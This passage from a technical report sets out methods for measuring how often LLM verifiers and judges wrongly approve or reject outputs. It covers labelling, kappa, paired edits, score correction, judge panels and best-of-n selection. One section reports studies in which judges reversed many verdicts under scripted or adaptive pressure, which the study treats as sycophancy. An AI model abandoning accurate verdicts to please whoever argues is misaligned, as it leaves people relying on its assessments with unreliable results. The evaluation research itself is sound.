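Because the tester doesn't know the TNR in advance, about 385 wrong outputs is a safe target. Many tests have far fewer. The thousand-output example had only 75, of which the verifier rejected 19. The Wilson interval, which works better than the simple formula for small samples and extreme rates, is 17% to 36% for the TNR. The interval for the TPR is narrower, 94.5% to 97.1%, because it is based on 925 correct outputs.

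Wrong outputs are hard to find when most work is correct, but a tester can estimate TNR with fewer labels by sampling approvals and rejections separately and then weighting the counts. In the earlier batch, a tester could label all 56 rejected outputs and find 19 wrong, then label a random quarter of the 944 approved ones and find about 14 wrong. Multiplying the 14 by four gives an estimated 56 false approvals. The verifier therefore caught 19 of an estimated 75 wrong outputs, a TNR of about 25%, and the test took 292 labels instead of 1,000. The interval is wider, though, because the estimate of false approvals rests on only 14 cases. Collecting wrong outputs only from the verifier's rejections would give a TNR of 100%, since the set would contain only errors that the verifier had caught.

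These formulas also assume that the outputs are independent, but many answers to the same question provide much less information than the same number of answers to different questions. Zhu's judge wrongly accepted 10.4% of about 800 missing checklist items. Treating each item as a separate test would give an interval of roughly 8% to 13%. But the items came from only 13 questions, and the errors clustered by question, so the proper interval was 5.5% to 15.5%.

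The accuracy of Zhu's judge also depends on how unreadable verdicts are counted. With a pass mark of five items, its accuracy was 92.8% on the 180 answers with usable verdicts, but 79.5% on all 210 if every unusable output counts as an error.

### Labelling blind and testing again

At least two people should label each output independently, without seeing the verifier's verdict. Someone who knows the verifier approved an answer may check it less carefully. Having a second labeller also shows how often people disagree on the task. Thakur and colleagues had three people mark 1,200 trivia answers. Each agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time on average, so a single person labelled the rest, but few tasks produce that much agreement.

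When most outputs are correct, even a few labelling mistakes can badly distort the measured TNR. Suppose a perfect verifier checks the batch of 925 correct and 75 wrong outputs, but 5% of the labels are wrong at random. About 46 correct outputs are then labelled "wrong", along with 71 that really are wrong. The verifier rightly approves the 46, so its measured TNR is only 61%. If 1% of the labels are wrong, it is 89%.

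People should therefore recheck apparent false approvals, mixed with cases where the verifier and the label agree, still without seeing the verifier's verdicts. If they recheck only disagreements, every correction favours the verifier, and mistakes it shares with the labellers stay hidden.

The test set should also resemble the work that the verifier will check. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the judges that Thakur and colleagues tested, rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of answers that were too incomplete to count as correct. Its overall TNR would therefore depend heavily on the mix of the two. The source of the errors also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers catch a smaller share of the errors that stronger models make.

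A judge that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges on MT-Bench, which compares judges with human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Developers need to repeat their own test when they change the judge or the model that produces the outputs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on four datasets, and no release was reliably more accurate than the one before it.

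### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many studies report how often a judge agrees with human labels. Percent agreement is the same as accuracy, so it has the same weakness when most outputs are correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the verdicts would match the labels if the verifier approved just as many outputs but picked them at random. In the thousand-output example, 92.5% of the outputs are labeled "correct" and the verifier approves 94.4%. By chance, 87.3% of outputs would be labeled correct and approved, and 0.4% would be labeled incorrect and rejected, for a chance agreement of 87.7%. The observed agreement is 90.7%, so κ is about 0.24. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

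The table shows percent agreement and kappa for three verifiers at different base rates.

| Verifier | 50% correct | 92.5% correct | 99% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50%, κ = 0 | 92.5%, κ = 0 | 99%, κ = 0 |
| TPR 96%, TNR 25% | 60.5%, κ = 0.21 | 90.7%, κ = 0.24 | 95.3%, κ = 0.08 |
| TPR 95%, TNR 95% | 95%, κ = 0.90 | 95%, κ = 0.71 | 95%, κ = 0.26 |

Kappa is low for a verifier that approves everything, but it can also be low for a good verifier when wrong outputs are rare. The verifier in the last row has the same error rates throughout, yet its kappa falls from 0.90 to 0.26. A low kappa can therefore mean that the verifier is poor or that the set contains few wrong outputs. It also doesn't show whether the verifier is too lenient or too strict.

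Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to a similar measure, Scott's π, because of theoretical problems with kappa. Scott's π calculates chance agreement from the average of the two approval rates. Scott's π is also about 0.24 in the thousand-output example, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem of unbalanced sets.

A low kappa can be informative even when agreement is high. *AdversaBench* (2026), an automated search for prompts that make models fail, reports that two of its judges agreed 87% of the time with a kappa of −0.053. One judge passed about 3% of the outputs and the other about 10%, and they disagreed on about 13%, so they can't have passed any of the same ones. They agreed that most outputs were failures but didn't agree on which ones were acceptable.

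Percent agreement and kappa are comparable only when both cover the same cases. Norman and colleagues found that agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if three verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.78, not the roughly 0.48 they report. More likely, much of the gap arises because their percentage leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them.

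A single figure can also hide large differences between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges assessed replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The kappa between their majority verdict and the human consensus was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 on individual criteria. Zhu's judge made 25 of its 85 errors on five of 130 checklist items, and a developer could rewrite those five.

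### Known-bad controls and paired edits

A known-bad control is an output the tester knows is wrong, often because the tester made it that way. Thakur and colleagues had judges mark sets of trivia answers that were all "Yes", all "Sure", or all repeats of the question. Some judges, notably Llama-2 70B, approved many of these even though they agreed fairly well with people on real answers. To check for wrong rejections, the researchers also submitted reference answers word for word, and some judges rejected a few.

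Such controls take almost no effort to run and immediately expose a verifier that approves everything. Running them routinely also helps catch a system that has started to record approvals by default. But a verifier that rejects "Sure" may still miss a subtle mistake, so these controls can't be used to estimate the TNR.

A more demanding test is to change one thing about an output and compare the verifier's verdicts before and after. The verdict should change if the edit breaks a correct output, but not if it only alters the layout or wording. The test needs both kinds of edit, because a verifier that approves everything will also give the same verdict after every harmless edit.

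*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used paired edits to test the verifier for its benchmark, in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. For each task, people wrote a correct sequence of actions that change something, such as sending an email. The verifier passes a run if the agent's changes match this sequence. It uses ordinary code to compare exact values, such as an email's ID, and a language model to compare free text. It also checks the order and timing of the actions.

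The researchers edited the correct sequences, knowing whether each edit would keep the sequence valid or break it, and checked whether the verifier's verdicts were right. Under its rules, for example, the verifier should accept two independent actions in either order but reject a reply to the wrong email. Tests like these run quickly, so a developer can repeat them after every change to the verifier. The researchers point out that the tests catch only mistakes that someone has anticipated, and that the edited sequences may not resemble what agents really do.

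They therefore also labelled 450 real runs by hand and compared their verifier with a simpler one that gave a model all the actions and criteria in a single prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B. The TNRs below are calculated from the published figures.

| Verifier | Agreement with labels | Share of approved runs that succeeded | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with all criteria in one prompt | 72% | 53% | 83% | about 67% |
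| Gaia2's verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% | over 99% |

About 300 of the runs were failures, enough to measure the simpler verifier's TNR to within roughly five points. Since both verifiers used the same model, the improvement came from splitting the work into small checks and doing most of them in code. This approach requires a known correct sequence of actions for every task. Gaia2's verifier also accepts only one way to make each change, so it fails an agent that sends a message through a different app from the one in the sequence.

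### Edits made by a model

Writing paired edits by hand takes time, but a language model can do much of the work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that rewrites a response so that it breaks the rubric. The tool can also change a response's spacing, wording or length without changing its meaning. For agents, it edits the record of a run message by message to introduce or remove a violation.

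People still have to check the edits. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records that the tool produced to break the rubric, mostly because the safety training of GPT-4o, the editing model, interfered with the edits. They also corrected two of the 16 records meant to satisfy the rubric. Without this review, the test could have counted a judge's correct approval of a harmless record as a false approval.

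Judges erred in different directions on these records. Claude Opus 4.5 approved 15 of the 16 acceptable ones but caught only 11 of the 16 violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 violations but approved only 12 of the acceptable records. Both were right on 26 of 32, so accuracy alone would have made them look the same. (The study calls a missed violation a false negative, which is a false approval in the terms used here.)

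With 16 records, though, the interval for Claude's TNR runs from 44% to 86%, and Gemini's from 64% to 97%. The RAND tests on other benchmarks were about as small, often with ten items each. Tests this small can reveal a serious fault, but they can't rank judges whose performance is fairly close.

### Repeated runs, reworded prompts and swapped order

The simplest test of consistency is to ask a judge the same question again. *Jagged Judges*, an August 2026 study by researchers at Meta, tested nine judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their tasks included assessing whether content was safe or toxic and whether AI had written a text. The researchers repeated each request ten times, added a random string of characters to the instructions, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average, between 2% and 9% of each judge's verdicts changed.

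Arguing with the judges had a much larger effect. Scripted objections, such as a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, changed 25% to 71% of verdicts over as many as ten turns. When another model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, it changed 62% to 91% of verdicts. A judge's stability under repetition didn't predict how well it withstood pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge across the simple changes, with only 2% of its verdicts differing, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

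When judges changed their verdicts under scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of the changes were away from the ground truth. This shows that the pressure didn't make verdicts more accurate, but not that judges give up correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones. The study takes the figures as a sign that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment, but a judge that was right on 60% of items and changed its yes-or-no verdicts at random would also move away from the truth in 60% of its changes.

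The study deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts that changed under scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower. Most verifiers give one verdict and never receive an objection, so the 2% to 9% figure is more relevant to them. The results under pressure matter for systems in which an agent can dispute a rejection.

*Jagged Judges* used random characters instead of rewording the instructions because a small change to a policy's wording can change its meaning. Rewording is still worth testing if people agree that the versions set the same standard. Thakur and colleagues tried four prompts, from a bare request to full guidelines with examples. The best judges' agreement with people barely changed, but most weaker judges agreed less when they got more instructions.

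Testing a judge that compares two answers requires swapping their order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts after a swap, and the MiniMax judges changed 12% to 15%. The rate can depend on how hard the comparison is. In Norman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini changed 13% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench.

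A verifier that checks one output at a time can also be sensitive to the order of items on a checklist. Zhu's judge was wrong about 14.4% of the items that came first on their checklists, compared with 4.7% of all items. The first items may have been harder, and shuffling the checklists would show whether they were.

To isolate the effect of an edit, testers have to compare the judge's verdicts before and after it. The RAND tool's published scores instead compare verdicts with the expected label. On HarmBench, a set of potentially harmful responses, the judges averaged 50% to 62% after changes in spacing and 72% after paraphrasing. Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disturb judges more than changes in wording. However, a judge also lost points if it was wrong before the edit and stayed wrong, even though the edit didn't change its verdict. On another set, FORTRESS, the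 judges scored higher after changes in spacing (73% to 83%) than after paraphrasing (58%).

Consistency tests are most useful for finding items that need a closer look. In *Jagged Judges*, the best predictor of an unstable verdict was disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure was applied. Its average correlation with instability was 0.59 in magnitude, compared with 0.42 for a judge's inconsistency over repeated runs. A developer with a limited budget for human labels could start with the outputs on which several judges disagree, as long as the labelled set also includes a random sample of the others.

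### What benchmarks of verifiers measure

Published benchmarks can help a developer choose which judges to test. JudgeBench and RewardBench both present pairs of answers, and the judge has to pick the better one. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Norman and colleagues measured 96% agreement for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 67% for GPT-4o. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so some of these judges may do better in normal use. Pairwise tests like these cannot show whether a judge approves too much.

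*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests the kind of verdict a verifier gives. The judge is given an instruction, a real response from a model and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets the criterion. The benchmark has 2,034 easy cases and 1,452 hard ones, and reports balanced accuracy, on which a verifier that approves everything scores 50%.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on hard cases |
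|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 84.4% on the easy cases but barely better than chance on the hard ones. Four capable judges had disagreed on the hard cases, so the scores don't predict accuracy on ordinary work. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge is more prone to wrongly approve or wrongly reject. These results are from early 2026, and newer models would probably score higher.

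### When the ground truth is disputed

All these tests except the consistency checks assume that the ground-truth labels are correct. How closely a judge can match the labels depends partly on how well people agree with one another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compares judges with human annotators on two datasets. On PandaLM, a dataset of paired answers, human annotators had a kappa of 0.92 and the best judge reached 0.75, so judges had room to improve. On a set of graded technical answers, people had a kappa of only 0.56 and the best judge reached 0.62. A higher score on the second set could mean that a judge is more accurate, or only that it better matches the habits of one group of annotators.

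More careful labelling can't remove every disagreement, because some outputs have more than one reasonable verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such rating tasks indeterminate. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, can depend on cultural context. Testers usually make each rater choose one verdict and treat the most common choice as the truth. This mixes up what raters believe with how they choose when two verdicts seem reasonable.

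Suppose 100 people rate a comment. Forty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 20 think only "not toxic" is, and 40 think both are. If the last 40 give the writer the benefit of the doubt and answer "not toxic", that label wins 60 to 40, and a judge that answers "toxic" is marked wrong. Yet 80 of the 100 raters consider "toxic" reasonable. The judge may assess the comment as people do and differ only in which label it picks when both are reasonable.

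Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The usual method of choosing a judge picked one that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allows for several reasonable verdicts. The researchers suggest letting raters mark every verdict they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with a clear rule for its use. A developer then has to decide, as a matter of policy, what share of raters must find an output acceptable before the verifier should approve it. That decision affects which verdicts count as false approvals.

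When human labels are too expensive, testers may use other models to establish the ground truth, as Vaugrante and Hagendorff partly did. Pan and colleagues relied on models for nearly all of *RubricEval*'s labels. Four judges first assessed every criterion, and the researchers discarded those on which all four agreed. The four then judged the remaining criteria again, one at a time. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label, and the case was classed as easy. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read their reasons. If these two agreed, their verdict became the label, and the case was classed as hard.

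So o3 helped set the labels on which it later ranked first. On a separate set of disputed cases, o3 agreed with human labels 79.9% of the time. That is about five points below its balanced accuracy on the hard cases, though the two measures aren't quite the same. Two people also checked a sample of 160 *RubricEval* labels and agreed with 85% of them. If the other 15% are wrong, a perfect judge would score only about 85% on the sample, and a judge that made the same mistakes as the labelling models would score higher.

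Agreement among models is a risky ground truth, especially for measuring false approvals. A test that treated the unanimous verdicts of Jain and colleagues' fourteen judges as correct would have penalised verifiers for rejecting the invalid comments that all fourteen approved.

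## Correcting a biased score and combining several verifiers

Once a developer has measured a verifier's error rates, they can work back from the share of outputs it approved to the share that were really correct. Let w be that true share. The verifier approves most of the correct outputs and some of the wrong ones, so its approval rate is

p = w × TPR + (1 − w) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for w gives

w = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

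This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Its denominator is Youden's index, J.

In the thousand-output example, p is 94.4% (94.425% before rounding), the TPR is 96% and the TNR is 25%. The formula gives 0.19425 / 0.21 = 92.5%, which is the true share.

A lenient verifier can also produce a score that is too low. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge's raw score is too high when the true share of correct outputs is below a certain point and too low when it is above that point. For this verifier, the point is 94.9%, so if 99% of the outputs were correct, the verifier would approve only about 96%.

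The correction is only as accurate as the TPR and TNR used in it. Dividing by a J of 0.21 also magnifies any error in p almost fivefold. The table shows the estimate for the same approval rate under different error rates.

| | TNR 20% | TNR 25% | TNR 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 95% | 96.2% | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| TPR 96% | 90.2% | 92.5% | 93.9% |
| TPR 97% | 84.9% | 88.3% | 90.5% |

The true share is about 90% if the TNR is 20%, and about 94% if it is 30%. But a one-point error in the TPR moves the estimate by more than four points, because most of the outputs are correct. A developer therefore needs an accurate TNR to know which errors get through, and an even more accurate TPR to correct the average score of a good model.

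### How uncertain a corrected score is

A corrected score is uncertain because the developer estimates both the approval rate and the error rates from samples. For large samples, the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues use extends roughly this far on either side of the estimate:

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + w² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ) / J

Here n is the number of outputs the judge checked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs in the calibration set, the labelled outputs that supply the error rates. (The full version adds small adjustments for small samples.)

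Suppose people have labelled 75 wrong and 925 correct outputs, and the judge then checks 1,000 outputs from a new model that is also 92.5% correct. The margin is 9.4 points, so the interval runs from about 83% to 100%. Checking a million outputs instead would reduce the margin only to 6.6 points. If people had labelled 1,000 of the new model's outputs and counted the correct ones, the margin would have been 1.6 points.

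Lee and colleagues worked out when calibrating a judge beats counting human labels directly. If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 85% for calibration to do better. If both are 95%, calibration does better as long as the true share being estimated is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

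How a developer divides the labels between correct and wrong outputs also affects the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, say ten outputs of each kind, and using the estimated error rates to decide how to split the rest. For the judge in the example, the best split under the variance formula is about 15% wrong outputs and 85% correct ones. The split doesn't have to match the mix in the new batch, since neither error rate depends directly on the base rate.

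In simulations with a TPR of 90%, a TNR of 70% and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true share. But the corrected intervals can be too wide to be useful. They were 18 to 27 points wide with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena.

### When the error rates are known only within bounds

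A developer with few labels may know only a range for each of a judge's error rates. The simplest approach is to put the ends of each range into the formula. If the TPR is between 95% and 97% and the TNR is between 20% and 30%, the corners of the table above give a true share between 85% and 98%.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give bounds for cases in which only the minimum rates are known:

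(p + TNR_min − 1) / TNR_min ≤ w ≤ p / TPR_min

With minimums of 95% for the TPR and 20% for the TNR, the true share could be anywhere from 72% to 99%. It would be 72% if the judge approved every correct output and caught only a fifth of the wrong ones, which the approval rate alone can't rule out.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of verdicts to get a single estimate. The method searches for the true share and error rates that make both sets of data most likely, considering only error rates within limits derived from the human labels. These limits get narrower as labels accumulate.

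The limits stop the estimate from following chance patterns in a small sample. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. Because this measure squares the errors, the typical error fell by at most about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

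If the limits are too narrow and miss the true rates, they create a bias that more data won't remove. Shen and colleagues count a failure as the positive, but in this report's terms, they show that a mistaken TPR does the most damage when wrong outputs are rare, as in the table above. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly warns that although limits on a judge's error rates make a statistical test more sensitive, the test may raise false alarms more often than it should if the judge is worse than the limits allow.

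### When the error rates change

The correction fixes the average but doesn't change any individual verdict. In the thousand-output example, the developer learns that about 75 outputs are wrong, but 56 of them are still among the 944 approved, and the formula can't identify which ones.

It also repairs the average only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the calibration set. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error that results when the rates differ:

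error = ( w × (new TPR − old TPR) + (1 − w) × (old TNR − new TNR) ) / old J

Suppose a new model is also 92.5% correct, but its mistakes are subtler, so the example judge's TNR falls from 25% to 15%. The corrected score would be 3.6 points too high. If the TPR fell from 96% to 93% instead, the score would be 13 points too low.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that such changes are likely when the new model is stronger. For agents, the length of the record may matter. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judges of web agents approved 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Long records may also differ in other ways, so length isn't necessarily the cause.

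Correcting scores is especially risky when comparing two models. If a developer corrects both scores with the same error rates, the formula divides the gap between them by J, which can exaggerate the lead but never change which model is ahead. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49.

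Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them before trusting a comparison. This check can still miss problems. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was not statistically significant, and the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind although the two models were practically tied.

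The safest remedy is to have people label a random sample of the new outputs. Suppose they check 200 of the 1,000 outputs and find 185 correct, but the judge approved 189 of them. The judge's approval rate on the sample was 2 points too high, so the developer subtracts 2 points from the judge's overall score of 94.4% to get 92.4%. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. It needs no assumption about earlier models, but the sample must be random. On a calibration set with half its outputs wrong, this judge's approval rate would be 35.5 points too high, and subtracting that from the overall score would give 58.9%.

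In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues gave the Rogan–Gladen formula the exact average error rates from the calibration data. The corrected scores were still off by 24.5 points for one agent and never ranked all four correctly in 250 runs. Methods based on random human audits had a bias below 0.3 points for every agent.

A weak judge adds very little when labels from a random sample are already available. For a model that is 92.5% correct, 200 labels alone give a margin of error of 3.7 points. According to a formula in Shen and colleagues' paper, adding unlimited verdicts from the example judge would reduce this only to about 3.5. A judge with a TPR and TNR of 95% would reduce it to 2.5.

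Auditors who keep checking the result and stop as soon as it looks decisive can't rely on ordinary 95% intervals. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated these intervals after each of 3,000 outputs, they contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of runs, but they were wider.

### Majority votes and vetoes

Combining several judges might stop a wrong output from passing, which correcting a score can't do. The usual method is a majority vote, which works well when each judge is right more often than not. Lenient judges approve most wrong outputs, so a majority vote can reject fewer of them than a single judge would. If three judges each reject 25% of wrong outputs and err independently, a majority vote rejects only 16%.

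A veto suits lenient judges better. If any one of the three judges can reject an output, together they reject 58% of wrong outputs and still approve 88% of correct ones. The veto combines more evidence and also applies a stricter threshold.

Jain and colleagues compared voting rules for fourteen AI judges of feedback on student programs. For each of the six models with human labels, they measured the gap between the share of comments that a rule approved and the share that was valid. The largest gap was 17.6 points for the worst single judge. A majority vote reduced it only to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unusable.

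The majority rule approved a comment only if at least eight judges called it valid, so a missing vote had the same effect as a rejection. A comment with seven votes for "valid", two for "invalid" and five missing would fail. After the researchers recovered many of the missing verdicts, for example by matching comments that a judge had copied inexactly, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

The best voting rule was a veto that rejected a comment if at least four judges called it invalid. Missing votes can't trigger the veto, so repairing the data made little difference. The veto's largest error was 2.8 points. Its TPR was 95.5% and its TNR was 30.9%, compared with a TNR of 19.2% for the majority vote. A rule that required ten "valid" votes did slightly worse because it treated missing votes as rejections.

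The veto still approved more than two thirds of the invalid comments. Its score was accurate largely because its errors cancelled. In a batch with 925 valid comments and 75 invalid ones, it would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly approve about 52. Jain and colleagues also needed labelled data to find that four votes worked best, so the rule could do worse on a new model or task.

### Regression on labelled models

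Jain and colleagues got better scores by applying the approval-rate equation to all the judges and models at once. Fourteen judges and fourteen models give 196 approval rates. There are only 42 unknowns, which are each model's true share of valid comments and each judge's TPR and TNR. A regression finds the values that best reproduce the 196 rates while staying close to what human labels show about some of the models.

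Without human labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points, because it couldn't separate the models' quality from the judges' leniency. Labels for one model were enough to match the best veto. With five labelled models, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

Jain and colleagues describe this as a twofold improvement on the veto's 2.8 points, but they are comparing an average with a maximum. The 2.8 is the largest of the veto's six errors, while the 1.2 is averaged across tests, because each test with five labelled models leaves only one to predict. Guessing that each model would match the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points, so the regression does help, though less than the twofold claim suggests.

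It also requires a lot of labelling, with about 200 hours spent annotating five of the models. And the regression assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model, so its estimate could be wrong for a new model with subtler errors, just as the simpler formula's is.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose fourteen judges erred independently, and each approved 96% of valid comments and rejected 25% of invalid ones. A four-vote veto, which rejects any comment that at least four judges reject, would then approve 99.8% of valid comments and reject 48% of invalid ones. Jain and colleagues' panel approved 95.5% of valid comments and rejected 31% of invalid ones. No voting rule can catch the many invalid comments that all fourteen judges approved.

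A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel counts as k independent votes when ρ is 0 and as one vote when ρ is 1. Adding judges can never raise that number above 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The ground truth for each of 1,000 items was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

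The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a developer would need labelled data to identify that judge. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent.

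Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.39 for judges from different developers and about 0.44 for judges from the same developer, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different developers.

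Asking one judge several times is even less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, errors in repeated verdicts from the same model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. Five votes from the smallest judge raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors seem to overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes carry about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

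Wrong labels in the benchmark could account for part of this overlap. If 3% of the labels were wrong, three independent judges that were each right 95% of the time would appear to be 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33, because all three would usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled items. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of random label errors only for a panel of older, weaker models, and found that it was small.

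Adding five weaker models and three Gemini models to the three judges raised the panel's number of effective votes to 3.8, but the accuracy of its majority vote fell from 93.3% to 91.5%. The number of effective votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap and doesn't measure how good the judges are.

Shared errors can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote from ten judges as a separate observation, up to 28% of their comparisons were statistically significant only because of that choice. Each judged item should count as one observation, however many judges vote on it.

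Better ways of combining votes can't supply evidence that the judges lack. Weighting Kohli's judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%, while a method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone lowered it to 70.7%. Such methods usually assume that judges' errors are independent. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that without this assumption or some outside check, the verdicts are compatible with any true share of correct outputs from 0% to 100%, so even a panel that agrees on everything could be entirely right or entirely wrong.

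A panel therefore needs the same test as a single judge. The developer can treat the panel's combined verdict as the output of one verifier, measure its TPR and TNR on labelled outputs, and correct its score in the same way. Jain and colleagues' veto requires fourteen times as many verdicts as a single judge, for a small gain. Its J is 0.26, compared with 0.21 for the typical judge, so the correction magnifies an error in the approval rate 3.8 times instead of 4.8.

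## What false approvals do when verdicts select outputs or train models

If a verifier's verdicts are only used to calculate an average score, a developer can correct the average for the verifier's errors. That correction doesn't help when the verdicts select a user's answer or train a model, because each false approval can then give the user a wrong answer or reinforce bad behaviour.

### Selecting from many attempts

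A simple way to use a verifier is to let a model attempt a problem several times and submit an attempt that the verifier approves. Suppose 20% of attempts are correct, and the verifier approves 90% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it approves 18 of the 20 correct ones and 24 of the 80 wrong ones. Only 18 of the 42 approved attempts, or about 43%, are correct.

Drawing more attempts makes the verifier more likely to approve at least one, but doesn't change the 43%. The table assumes that the system submits the first approved attempt, or nothing if the verifier approves none.

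| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is correct | The system submits a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | 43% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 43% |

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the general formula, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that an approved attempt is correct = odds that any attempt is correct × TPR / FPR

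In the example, the odds that an attempt is correct go from 1 to 4 before checking to 3 to 4 after approval. Selection therefore depends on the ratio of the TPR to the false approval rate, whereas Youden's index, J, is the difference between them. A stricter verifier with a TPR of 30% and a false approval rate of 1% has a J of only 0.29, compared with 0.60 for the verifier in the example, but 88% of what it approves is correct. It requires more computing time because it approves about one attempt in 15 instead of one in 2.4.

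False approvals do the most damage on hard problems, which also need the most attempts. If only 1% of attempts are correct, even a verifier that approves 90% of correct attempts and 1% of wrong ones will approve slightly more wrong attempts than correct ones.

A trial with few attempts can hide the harm that false approvals may cause when there are many. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that the loss from false approvals is at most the number of attempts times the false approval rate, compared with a verifier that approves correct answers at the same rate but never approves wrong ones. At a false approval rate of 1%, five attempts can lose at most 5 percentage points. At 100 attempts, the bound reaches 100 points, so it no longer limits the loss.

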